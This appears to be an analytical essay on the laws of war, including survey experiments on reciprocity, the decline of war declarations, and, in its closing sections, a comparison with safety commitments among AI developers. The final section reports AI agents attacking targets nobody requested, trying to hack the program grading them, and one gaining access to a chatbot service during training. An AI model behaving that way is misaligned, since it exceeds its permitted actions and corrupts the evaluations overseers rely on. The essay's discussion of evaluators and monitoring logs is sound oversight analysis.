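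Chilton's reciprocity argument concerned an enemy's promise, but Chu (2019), in *A Clash of Norms*, used survey experiments on how the United States should treat prisoners of war to test how people respond to an enemy's conduct. The law bans reprisals against prisoners, so people who had fully accepted it would oppose abusing captives even if the enemy abused American ones. Chu also considered that people might see the law as a conditional commitment, which would make them more willing to retaliate in kind.

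Chu's results support the second view. Americans' preferences depended on the enemy's behaviour, most strongly among people who believed that the United States was legally committed to treating prisoners humanely. Chu concludes in *Essays on liberal norms, public opinion, and the law of war* (2018) that knowledge of the law can make people more willing to endorse violations in response to the enemy's violations.

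On this evidence, the law does not weaken the wish to retaliate and may strengthen it. The evidence that it strengthens the wish is weaker, because it comes from comparing people who believe their country is bound by a treaty with people who don't, rather than comparing randomly assigned groups. People who hold this belief may differ from others in many ways, such as how closely they follow the news.

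Chu's result resembles Morrow's finding that governments respond more strongly to each other when both have ratified the relevant treaty. It also gives some support to the assumption that voters see the enemy's violations as releasing a democracy from its promise. If so, the audience cost would shrink once the enemy breaks the rules.

### Why earlier studies missed the effect

Earlier experiments found that the enemy's conduct did not affect public opinion. Chu attributes this finding to their control groups, whose members were told nothing about the enemy and could assume anything.

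Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 per cent of people approve of harsh treatment when they read that the enemy abuses prisoners, and 20 per cent approve when they read that the enemy treats them well. If people who read nothing assume that the enemy is abusive, about 40 per cent of them will approve too. A researcher who compares them with the first group will find no effect, even though the enemy's conduct can change approval by 20 percentage points. To detect that effect, the researcher has to compare the people who read about abuse with those who read about good treatment.

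Experiments on law have a similar weakness, which Chilton and Linos call pretreatment. Many Americans already know that international law forbids torture, so they learn nothing new from reading it in a survey. This usually makes the measured effect of law too small. They suggest using hypothetical events or obscure rules, about which respondents have no settled views.

### How large the effect of law is

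Chilton and Linos collect the results of other American experiments on wartime conduct. Geoffrey Wallace tested attitudes to torturing captured combatants, and Sarah Kreps and Wallace tested attitudes to drone strikes. Chilton and Mila Versteeg, another law professor, later repeated Wallace's experiment on torture with some changes.

| Experiment | Respondents | Legal information | Shift toward compliance |
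|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace, torture (2013) | 2,817, representative sample | Torture would violate US legal commitments | 6 points |
| Chilton, bombing (2015) | 1,813, Mechanical Turk | The laws of war require care for civilians | 12 points |
| Kreps and Wallace, drones (2016) | 2,394, representative sample | Strikes violate sovereignty or kill too many civilians | 6–8 points |
| Chilton and Versteeg, torture (2016) | 2,159, online panel | International law forbids torture | 2 points, not significant |

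The two torture experiments may be consistent with each other, although their results appear to conflict. If half of each sample read the legal information, the margins of error are about four points, which puts Wallace's effect between roughly 2 and 10 points and the later experiment's between −2 and 6. Both results are compatible with a true effect of 4 points.

An effect of that size would matter only when opinion is fairly evenly divided. Chilton and Linos point out that support for the policies in these surveys often starts between 40 and 60 per cent, so a few points can change which side has a majority. They add that smaller margins usually decide elections. They accept that raising support from 20 to 30 per cent might do little to influence a government.

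These figures cannot be compared directly with the effect of enemy conduct, because the studies asked different questions about different acts. The closest comparison is within Chilton's 2015 experiment, where law shifted opinion three times as much as the added promise of reciprocity. But that promise was added to the legal argument, which had already changed some respondents' minds, and Chu's work suggests that an enemy's actual treatment of prisoners influences opinion more than Chilton's small extra shift implies.

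### What French and British respondents thought

In *The Laws of War and Public Support for Foreign Combatants*, Lupu and Wallace (2024) studied a different audience, people in powerful countries watching someone else's war. They surveyed national samples in the United States, Britain and France between March and August 2019. Respondents read about an armed opposition fighting the government of an unnamed country, then learned whether each side had been "following" or "violating" international laws on how combatants may fight. Lupu and Wallace randomized each side's conduct separately and changed only that word between versions.

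The table shows average approval of how each side was fighting, from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

| Country | Respondents | Government: violating | Government: following | Opposition: violating | Opposition: following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,009 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Britain | 2,198 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| France | 2,051 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

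All six differences are statistically significant. With about 1,000 people on each side of every comparison, the margin of error on a difference is probably no more than 0.03. (The British figure of 0.33 may be a slip, since the article reports a 55 per cent increase for that group, which implies a starting point of about 0.36.)

Expressing approval commits respondents to little, so Lupu and Wallace also asked what they wanted their own governments to do. The share of Americans who would send troops to help the opposition rose from about 8.5 to 16 per cent when the opposition followed the law. In Britain it rose only from 5 to 7 per cent, and in France it did not rise significantly. Compliance had a similarly modest effect on support for helping the foreign government, and the effect was not significant in the United States.

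The answers on economic policy suggest that respondents had little desire to punish violations. On a scale where 1 meant strong support for sanctions, 4 meant doing nothing and 7 meant strong support for aid, the averages for governments that broke the laws of war were between 4.2 and 4.6, so respondents leaned slightly toward helping even these governments. Support for aid was stronger when governments complied, with averages of about 5 in all three countries.

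This experiment is more relevant to the pressure from allies and trading partners that Appel and Prorok describe than to whether voters restrain their own government. Unlike Chu, Lupu and Wallace found no evidence that respondents judged one side's violations more leniently when the other side was also violating the law. Chu's criticism of control groups cannot explain this difference, because every respondent learned how both sides were behaving. The most likely reason is that Chu asked about the respondents' own country, whose soldiers might suffer in enemy hands, while Lupu and Wallace asked about a conflict between others, in which respondents had no one to protect by retaliating.

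### Wars that exist only on paper

All these respondents answered a few questions at home about a hypothetical war. They risked nothing and gave their opinions moments after reading the legal information. Sceptics would expect concern for law to fade once a country's own interests were at stake.

Lupu and Wallace tried to test this in March 2024 with 549 Americans, varying how far the foreign war affected US interests and how much it would cost to get involved. Compliance raised approval of the foreign government more when interests were high (from 0.35 to 0.55) than when they were low (from 0.43 to 0.53). The result counts against the sceptics, but each average comes from fewer than 150 people, and reading a sentence about national interests is a weak substitute for facing a real war.

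Wallace's *Condemning or Condoning the Perpetrators* used a survey that the Red Cross conducted in 1999 in eleven countries, several of them with recent or continuing conflicts. People who knew more about the laws of war were less willing to accept the abuse of prisoners, but their knowledge made little difference to their views on attacking civilians. These respondents had far more experience of war than the usual American sample. However, knowledge of the law was not randomly assigned, and people who already disliked cruelty may have been more likely to learn the rules or remember them.

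The wording of a scenario can also influence the answers. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that Americans cared relatively little about the targeting of foreign civilians or the taboo on nuclear weapons. Carpenter and Montgomery repeated a key question with variations and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They told UMass Amherst that Americans are more willing to go along with war crimes when the Geneva Conventions aren't mentioned, and the original scenario didn't mention them. This is some evidence that invoking the law matters, but it also means that pollsters can raise or lower support for atrocities by choosing what to leave out. Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen go further in *Breaking Bad*, arguing that taking part in such surveys can itself prime Americans to accept war crimes.

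### Other countries and other publics

American samples are a narrow basis for a theory about democracies. Chilton and Linos note that Mechanical Turk workers are not representative even of Americans, but cite a study that repeated several experiments and found much the same effects in representative samples.

Results from other countries are harder to dismiss. In an earlier experiment, Lupu and Wallace asked about a government that broke international human rights law while repressing an opposition group. Hearing about the violation moved opinion 8 points toward the law in India and 4 points away from it in Israel, and had no effect in Argentina. In Kyrgyzstan, support for an investigation by the International Criminal Court was 10 points lower when it would take place at home. These studies did not ask about conduct in a war between states. But Chilton and Linos observe that the backlash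 appeared where international law had become politically contested. That is likely to be the case in a country accused of war crimes during a war.

### From disapproval to a cost for leaders

A voter who dislikes a violation may not vote against the leader who ordered it. None of the experiments on wartime conduct described here recorded a vote. A real voter would weigh the violation against the economy, the course of the war and everything else the government had done.

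It is also unclear whether people object to the broken promise. In an experiment on solitary confinement in American prisons, Chilton asked follow-up questions to find out why mentioning human rights treaties had reduced support for the practice by 4 points. Respondents had become more likely to think that solitary confinement fell short of international standards, but he found no evidence that they had come to think it more important to honour commitments. If people reason the same way about war, a government could lose nearly as much public support for violating a well-known norm as for violating a treaty it had ratified, and ratification would add less to audience costs than Morrow's theory requires.

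Politicians might respond to the law directly, without pressure from voters. Chilton and Linos describe a study of German members of parliament in which those who considered international law most legitimate reacted most strongly to violations. These members were spread across the parties. However, politicians may have firmer opinions than the public, and the few studies of them leave it unclear whether their views are easier or harder to change than the public's.

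Voters in a real war would rarely learn of a violation as an undisputed fact, because the accused government usually denies it and its supporters may believe the denial. Lupu and Wallace accept that people receive conflicting reports and misinformation, but say they aimed to isolate the effect of one kind of message rather than reproduce this confusion. They add that news coverage of wars does use the language of international law. Their experiment can therefore show how people respond to such a report after reading it, but not how many would believe it.

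## Why states stopped declaring war

A government accused of breaking the laws of war can deny the violation or avoid saying that it is at war. Until the late 1940s, states formally declared about half of all interstate wars, according to *The Human Condition and the Laws of War* (2018), a Toynbee Prize Foundation interview with the political scientist Tanisha Fazal. They have declared almost none since. Fazal thinks the growth of the laws of war caused this change.

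### The record

Counts of declared wars vary. O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, cites Fazal's 2018 book, *Wars of Law*, for the finding that states declared about 65 per cent of wars in the nineteenth century and 9 per cent after 1945, with no declarations after 1972. *The Declaration of War in the Age of Internet* quotes a 2012 article by Fazal, which says that almost half of wars were declared before 1950 and only three have been since.

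In *Off the Menu*, Irajpanah and Schultz (2021) counted the cases again and found no declarations since 1945. They excluded domestic declarations of emergency, in which a government tells its own citizens that the country is at war but does not formally notify the enemy. The correction removes only a handful of cases, so it hardly changes the trend. Governments still make ambiguous statements of this kind. The online list *Declaration of war* includes claims that a state of war existed in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 and between Afghanistan and Pakistan in February 2026.

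Wars continued after states stopped declaring them, as Fazal points out in *The US Won't Declare War on ISIS* (Political Violence at a Glance). The United States last declared war on 4 June 1942, against Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. Fay (2018), in *Why America Won't Declare War*, cites an official count of 243 American uses of armed force abroad since then.

### What a declaration did

Hague Convention III of 1907 required its parties to give clear warning before starting hostilities against one another. The warning could be a declaration of war that gave reasons, or an ultimatum that threatened war if the other side refused its terms. The parties also had to notify neutral states, which did not have to treat the war as having begun until they received the notice or clearly knew of the war. A declaration therefore set the date on which the war began for neutral states, whose ships and trade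 then came under different rules.

A declaration also has effects at home. In the United States, for example, the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 allows the president to detain or deport citizens of an enemy country during a declared war. Dunlap (2016), a retired American general, thinks the legal and political effects of declaring war are still larger than many scholars suggest. But he accepts that the United Nations has largely removed the need for declarations, because the Security Council can authorize force and states may defend themselves without its permission.

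### Fazal's argument

Fazal's explanation has four steps:

1. States have written many more laws of war since the mid-nineteenth century.
2. Following these laws has become more costly, and so has getting caught breaking them.
3. A declaration of war removes any doubt that the laws apply.
4. Governments therefore avoid declaring war.

Fazal dates the growth of the laws of war from 1856, when states agreed on the first international code for war at sea. Many of the drafters in the late nineteenth century were serving or former soldiers. By 1949 nearly all were civilians, and humanitarian organisations later gained more influence. She thinks this split between "lawmakers" and "lawtakers" explains why the law moved from protecting the rights of armies to protecting civilians, and why it became harder for armies to comply with.

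Armies may have to give up military advantages to follow the laws of war, and they risk prosecution and demands for compensation if they don't. In Global Observatory's *Where Have All the Peace Treaties Gone?*, Fazal argues that the law now requires more than even the best-resourced army can do. She thinks the United States almost certainly violated the 1954 convention on cultural property when it failed to protect the National Museum of Iraq from looters.

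A government that has not declared war can call the fighting a "police action", "counterterrorism" or "counterinsurgency". Fazal became interested in the question after the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001 without a declaration and the Bush administration at first refused to apply the Geneva Conventions. However, the administration called its campaign a "war on terror". It argued that detainees were not prisoners of war because of the kind of fighters they were, which a formal declaration would not have settled.

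### The disappearance of peace treaties

Formal endings to wars have also become less common. O'Mahoney reports Fazal's finding that more than 70 per cent of interstate wars before 1950 ended with a peace treaty, compared with 15 per cent afterwards. The United States marked the end of its war in Iraq by lowering its mission's flag. In *The Demise of Peace Treaties in Interstate War*, Fazal (2013) argues that states avoid treaties for the same reason they avoid declarations, because signing one would mean admitting to a state of war and could expose leaders and soldiers to punishment for violations.

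Her main statistical finding is that states are less likely to sign peace treaties when more treaties on wartime conduct exist and when they have joined more of them. The number of treaties in existence is a weak measure of legal pressure, because it rose during the same period as the adoption of the UN Charter, the spread of nuclear weapons and decolonisation. The number each state has joined is more informative, since it can differ between states fighting in the same year. But states that join more treaties may also differ in other ways that affect how they end wars.

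Fazal worries that wars without treaties are more likely to resume, citing research that found peace lasts longer after formal agreements. This may be partly because enemies who are ready to stop fighting find it easier to sign an agreement. *From Treaties to Tweets* (2024) describes conflicts that fade and flare up without a clear end, such as the one between Armenia and Azerbaijan, which intensified in 2020 and again in 2023.

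Civil wars, by contrast, now end with peace treaties more often than they used to. Fazal finds that secessionist rebels are less likely than other rebels to target civilians, and that they publicise their compliance because they want existing states to recognise them. A formal commitment to the laws of war can help a group seeking statehood, but it mostly burdens established states, which already have that status.

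### What a state gains by not declaring war

The third step in Fazal's argument is the weakest, because under Common Article 2 the 1949 Geneva Conventions apply with or without a declaration. A government therefore cannot escape its duties to enemy prisoners by calling an invasion something else.

This also makes the timing awkward for Fazal's argument. Avoiding a declaration gave states a better legal excuse for not complying before 1949, when it was less clear that the treaties applied to undeclared wars. States stopped declaring war at about the time they closed that loophole. Fazal could reply that the 1949 conventions also made compliance more demanding, so governments had more reason to look for any remaining doubt about whether the treaties applied. But she would then need to show that governments benefited from that doubt.

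O'Mahoney objects that not declaring war has not protected leaders from accusations of war crimes. He also cites Irajpanah and Schultz's point that states have made large sacrifices to follow the laws of war in undeclared conflicts. Fazal herself says that the United States tried hard to comply in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Falklands War, one of the cases in her book, was also undeclared, yet Wallace gave Britain his lowest rating for abuse of Argentine prisoners.

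A state may still benefit from legal doubt in a minor clash, or when it fights an armed group on another state's territory, because lawyers can disagree about which rules apply. A government may also want to avoid the word "war" for political reasons, even if its lawyers know that the Geneva Conventions apply. Neither explains well why states stopped declaring war in large conflicts with other states.

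### The norm against war itself

Irajpanah and Schultz think the important change was in the law on starting wars. *If I Had a Rocket Launcher* explains that the UN Charter allows governments to use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorization. A declaration of war, once routine, came to look like an act of aggression and a sign of extreme aims. Declaring war could also make escalation harder to control and discourage other states from joining a coalition. Governments could instead report to the Security Council, under Article 51 of the Charter, that they were acting in self-defence.

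To support this, Irajpanah and Schultz analysed these self-defence claims and studied several undeclared wars. They found that 47 per cent of the states that fought interstate wars after 1945 had sought the Security Council's authorization, submitted an Article 51 notification, or both. The remaining states, more than half, must have stopped declaring war without using either procedure, so the UN system replaced declarations only in part.

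O'Mahoney agrees that norms against war were decisive but disagrees about how they worked. Irajpanah and Schultz doubt that calling a war something else achieves much, because everyone can still recognise it as a war. O'Mahoney replies that other governments also judge whether the use of force is justified. A state that declares war can no longer present its actions as self-defence or decolonisation. India, for example, took Goa from Portugal in 1961 and won wide acceptance by presenting the conquest as the end of colonial rule.

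He explains the decline of peace treaties in a similar way. Victors once used treaties to secure rights they had won in battle, and other states accepted the result. In 1895 Japan imposed a treaty on China that gave it Taiwan and 200 million silver taels. Russia, Germany and France objected to one transfer of territory because it threatened their own interests, but they did not object to imposed terms as such. After Japan invaded northern China in 1931, the United States and the League of Nations announced that they would not recognise any treaty obtained by such means. Japan and China signed an armistice in 1932 but no treaty redistributing rights.

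The contrast fits O'Mahoney's theory, but states had also adopted several treaties on wartime conduct between 1895 and 1931, so it does not rule out Fazal's. He also examines the peace agreements in her data from after 1945, which come from six wars:

| War | Agreement | Why it did not depend on others accepting a conquest |
|---|---|---|
| Spain and Morocco | Angra de Cintra, 1958 | Spain had already declared that it would withdraw |
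| India and Pakistan | Simla, 1972 | It covered only matters between the two states |
| Egypt and Israel | Peace treaty, 1979 | Israel withdrew to the earlier border, with an American guarantee |
| El Salvador and Honduras | Lima, 1980 | A joint commission would settle the border, with the International Court of Justice as a further step |
| Peru and Ecuador | Itamaraty and Brasilia agreements, 1995 | Four outside states guaranteed it |
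| Ethiopia and Eritrea | Algiers, 2000 | An impartial commission would draw the border |

All six cases fit O'Mahoney's theory, but they are an easy test of it. O'Mahoney expects treaties when the two sides do not need outside approval or can get it for some other reason, and those conditions cover most agreements two states would plausibly sign. The cases are better evidence against Fazal's theory, which does not explain why these states were willing to admit they had been at war.

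Domestic politics may also contribute. Fay argues that members of the US Congress avoid taking a formal position on a war because they might later regret it, and that voters rarely punish them for staying silent. This could help explain American practice, but not why autocracies also stopped declaring war.

Fazal debated the issue with Irajpanah and Schultz in *Security Studies*. Her later review, *Is War in Decline?*, gives international norms, laws and institutions a broader role in changing how governments present their wars. That is compatible with her original argument but leaves room for the norm against war that her critics emphasize.

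### Russia's "special military operation"

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine is a useful test because it is plainly a war between two states. On 24 February 2022 President Vladimir Putin announced a "special military operation" and defended the invasion under international law, claiming self-defence under Article 51, according to PRIO's *Russia Has Violated the Fundamental Rules of International Law* (2022). The lawyers Henderson and Ruys found his justifications without substance or credibility.

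If Putin hoped the label would create doubt about whether the laws of war applied, it failed. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for his arrest on war crimes charges in March 2023. He may still have had that aim, but Russia has publicly answered allegations of abuse by saying that its forces comply with the law, which implies that the law applies. Russia has tried Ukrainian prisoners as terrorists, which resembles the legal manoeuvring that Fazal describes. But this tactic depends on how Russia classifies the captives, and Russia could have used it even after declaring war.

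Putin's appeal to self-defence fits the rival accounts better, since he was trying to justify the use of force itself. O'Mahoney's version explains the choice of words more directly than Irajpanah and Schultz's. Avoiding a declaration did little to signal limited aims, since Russia went on to annex Ukrainian territory, but it let Putin avoid describing the invasion as a war of conquest. McMaster University's *Putin's Ukraine invasion* suggests another possible reason, which is that states address declarations of war to other sovereign states and Putin wanted to deny Ukraine that status.

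Ukraine has not formally declared war either, although it openly calls the conflict a war and insists that the Geneva Conventions apply. A wish to evade those conventions therefore seems unlikely to explain its decision. Irajpanah and Schultz's simpler claim, that declarations have become irrelevant, fits this case well. Ukraine could already defend itself lawfully and seek foreign weapons, so a declaration would have added little.

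### Avoiding the act that triggers a rule

Fazal's broader warning can be right even if she overstates how much the laws of war contributed to the decline of declarations. When a rule applies only after a government takes a formal step, the government can avoid the rule by skipping that step, and it has more reason to skip it when the rule is stricter.

The 1949 Geneva Conventions reduced this problem by applying whenever fighting occurs. They also changed when captors must send prisoners home. The 1929 convention required this as soon as possible after peace was concluded, while the Third Geneva Convention requires it once active hostilities stop. A state can therefore no longer postpone this duty by refusing to sign a peace treaty. It can still dispute whether a captive qualifies as a prisoner of war, or leave a treaty before a war begins, as Lithuania did with the ban on cluster munitions.

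Compliance scores capture little of this. Morrow and Jo rated the treatment of prisoners and civilians whether or not a war was declared, so calling a conflict something other than war would not keep a massacre out of their data. But their ratings, even the separate ones for declarations, cannot show that a government avoided a formal step because the rules had become stricter, or that it declined to sign a peace treaty. Lawfully withdrawing from a treaty is also not a violation, even if civilians lose protection as a result.

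Stricter rules may still do more good than harm. In a review of *Wars of Law*, Morrow's co-author Hyeran Jo (2019) points out that benefits such as more careful targeting could outweigh the side effects Fazal identifies. Fazal proposes giving the people who must follow the law a larger part in writing it. Armies might then be more willing to acknowledge that the rules apply, but civilians could lose some of the protection that Fazal says they gained when soldiers stopped dominating the drafting.

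## Restraint in AI development compared with restraint in war

An AI company that promises to stop once its models become dangerous has a reason not to announce that they have, much as governments have had reasons not to declare war. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, faced this problem before it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Under the old policy, a model that crossed a high capability threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare a crossing, as GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026).

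Anthropic made the change mainly because of its rivals. Several companies in the United States and China train the most capable models, known as frontier models. Each might prefer to slow down for safety, but a company that does so alone may fall behind. This looks like the problem of two armies that would both be better off if both kept a rule.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares his proposals for AI with the supervision of banks, aviation and medicines. The parallels in this section with gas, prisoners and reprisals are inferences from research on war, not claims by the AI companies, and they hold only as far as AI development resembles war in the relevant ways.

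### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The commitment applied regardless of what other developers did. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, but it adds that this has not happened yet.

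An appendix sets out what it will do in three situations:

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has, or will soon have, such a model can make that case | To match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
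| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The second promise resembles the *si omnes* clause of the Hague conventions, because a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from it. It is a little stronger than the Hague version, because only a competitor at the frontier, not any minor participant, can do this. The first promise applies when no competitor is close behind, which is when Anthropic gives up the least by holding back.

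If competitors are both close and careless, none of the three promises requires a delay. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider pausing" in situations the appendix does not cover, but a rival cannot rely on that.

The change may be smaller than it looks. *responsible scaling policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who pushed for the new policy, points out that earlier versions already warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. On this account, the old pledge was like a ratification of the gas protocol with an easily overlooked reservation.

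### Pauses that did not wait for rivals

Companies' actions in 2026 depended less on their rivals than these promises would suggest. In September OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, paused training and testing of its most capable models for safety and security work, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The pause put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, and the company did not know whether other developers had comparable standards, the Greek outlet InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). InfoCom also cites a report by the news site TechCrunch linking the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) gained access to a public chatbot service during a training task.

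Anthropic then delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay and that it could last longer, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work.

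Neither company waited for an agreement, so fear of a rival did not prevent restraint. But both steps were temporary, and Amodei presents his company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He says that American developers are usually a few months apart and sometimes six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay uses up only part of such a lead. OpenAI now cites what it lost by pausing as a reason for common standards, which suggests that it doesn't want to pause alone again.

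Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's proposals. If that is right, Google did not treat OpenAI's pause as a reason to stop releasing models. The releases do not show how careful Google was, since a company can test a model thoroughly and still release it quickly.

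### One pledge that a rival matched

The clearest case of one company answering another's restraint is a promise about inspection. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps in September:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
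3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without conditions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that his company would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

This looks like positive reciprocity, but both companies may have been reacting to the same events. Altman said that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had appeared in July. The same month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Amodei gives that attack as one of his two reasons for writing. Using the dates of first violations in war as evidence of retaliation has the same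 problem.

The first step has since spread beyond the two companies, at least as a recommendation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps for the industry. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed the voluntary accord. It is a joint commitment, but no one can enforce it in court.

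### Violations without a victim who notices

Most violations in war have victims, who may eventually report them. A company can train a model it promised not to train without harming anyone outside the company, and rivals may not find out until it releases the model, if they ever do. The entrepreneur Elon Musk said in response to Amodei that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If they did, outsiders could not tell whether a company had stopped development or was keeping its best model private.

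With the same invented payoffs as before and one-month rounds, the detection-delay formula gives a minimum monthly weight on the future of 0.5 for restraint to hold if rivals discover cheating after a month. The minimum rises to 0.89 if discovery takes six months and 0.94 if it takes a year.

Amodei proposes embedded evaluators and calls them the key step for making any commitment verifiable. They would check whether a company follows the training and safety practices it claims to. They would shorten the delay in the formula, much as neutral inspectors of prison camps do.

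The evaluators have had less access than the companies promised. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that developers have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access of an employee, because they have intellectual property to protect. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's rate of capability progress had almost doubled in a year, but that the company withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. A developer that opens its training methods to inspection may lose its lead over competitors, whereas a captor risks little by letting a neutral delegate inspect a prisoner-of-war camp.

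Evaluators could see everything and publish only their verdict. Rivals would then have to trust the evaluators, as belligerents trusted the Red Cross. This could work among American companies that accept the same evaluators. It does not yet help between the United States and China, and in his third step Amodei acknowledges how hard it would be to verify compliance by authoritarian governments.

Outside observers could also monitor hardware, since a large data centre is hard to hide, but its size does not show whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. Counting chips would also miss much of the recent progress. A METR employee, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says that a very large part of the acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

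### When retaliation means doing what one wanted to do anyway

Reciprocity works in the repeated game because each side is worse off when both break the rule. An AI developer responds to a rival's broken promise mainly by speeding up, which it may have wanted to do anyway.

Let m be what each side earns per round once both are racing. With the other payoffs unchanged, restraint holds when

dᵏ ≥ 2/(5 − m)

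The right side is 0.5 if m is 1, as in the original example, and 0.8 if m is 2.5. If m reaches 3, the company earns as much from a race as from mutual restraint, and the threat of a race no longer deters it. Morrow's battle model has the same limit.

Much therefore depends on how bad the developers think a race would be. Altman and Greg Brockman write, in a line quoted by Anews, that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), they also say that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. A company that believes both would assign a low m to a race at the most dangerous levels and a much higher one to ordinary competition.

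Amodei gives three reasons against stopping AI development altogether: authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are great, and he thinks companies can build it safely. Only the first reason would no longer apply if everyone stopped. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If he would not, a rival's promise to stop could not persuade him to stop too, though it might persuade him to slow down, which he already favours.

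Racing in response also puts people at risk who had no part in the violation. In this it resembles a reprisal against prisoners.

Unlike belligerents, companies within one country have a government above them that can regulate them. Amodei's second essay proposes a law that would let regulators block the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single noncompliant company could endanger the public. Such a law would replace reciprocity among American developers rather than strengthen it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the regulator would become the single point of failure and that large developers could shape the rules to keep out competitors.

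OpenAI's November proposal relies more on common standards and leaves open how anyone would enforce them. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than either company. Their bill would ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

None of this settles the relationship between the United States and China, where no higher authority exists and the comparison with warring states is closest. Amodei wants to combine talks with continued controls on exports of advanced chips. The United States could also use such controls to respond to violations without racing, because they slow China's development instead of speeding up American development.

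### A lead that nobody can reverse

An army that breaks a pact usually faces an enemy that can retaliate in the next battle. AI might protect a violator from retaliation for longer. Developers already use AI to help build the next models, and Amodei warns of full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. If a company reached that point in secret, others might discover it too late to catch up.

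Suppose there is a chance w that, by the time rivals find out, the cheater has a lead they cannot close, and that it then goes on earning 5 in every round. The condition for restraint becomes

dᵏ(1 − w) ≥ 0.5

These are the lowest monthly weights on the future at which restraint still pays:

| Months until discovery | No chance of an irreversible lead | 25 per cent chance | 40 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
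| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Above 50 per cent, no amount of patience is enough. The table also understates the value of quick discovery, because a cheater with twelve months of secrecy is more likely to build an irreversible lead than one with only one month.

Believing that the contest will end soon could have the same effect. A developer that expects the decisive breakthrough next year has little reason to accept mutual restraint, even if it is wrong about the date. Germany may have refused the Soviet offer in 1941 for a similar reason.

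Some evidence suggests that leads in AI development may not be permanent. The gaps between American developers are short, so rivals have so far been able to catch up. Amodei also does not think today's AI can build a successor without human involvement, though he expects that it may be able to soon.

As a safeguard, he proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop further frontier models, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. A waiting period would restrain honest companies automatically, but it would lower w for a dishonest one only if someone could check that it was waiting. An evaluator who needed a month to notice a breach could report it within a 60-day wait, but not within a 14-day one.

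### Companies, governments and AI agents

AI developers have trouble controlling their systems, much as governments at war have trouble controlling soldiers. Amodei describes how OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

Such acts are noise in the same sense as a prisoner killed against orders. The victim of a cyberattack from a company's computers may not know whether the company intended it. The danger would be greater if the victim were a government agency in another country and the company had ties to its own government. In *Part 2*, Amodei welcomes the White House's steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China. A hotline lets a government say quickly that an attack was an accident, but a government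 that ordered the attack could say the same.

AI agents differ from soldiers in ways that both strengthen and weaken the analogy. Soldiers vary in their willingness to break rules, but many agents may be copies of the same model, so a flaw in one can be shared by all. But a developer can record what every copy does and can change or shut them all down, which no army can do with its soldiers. Anthropic says it will keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for concerning behaviour.

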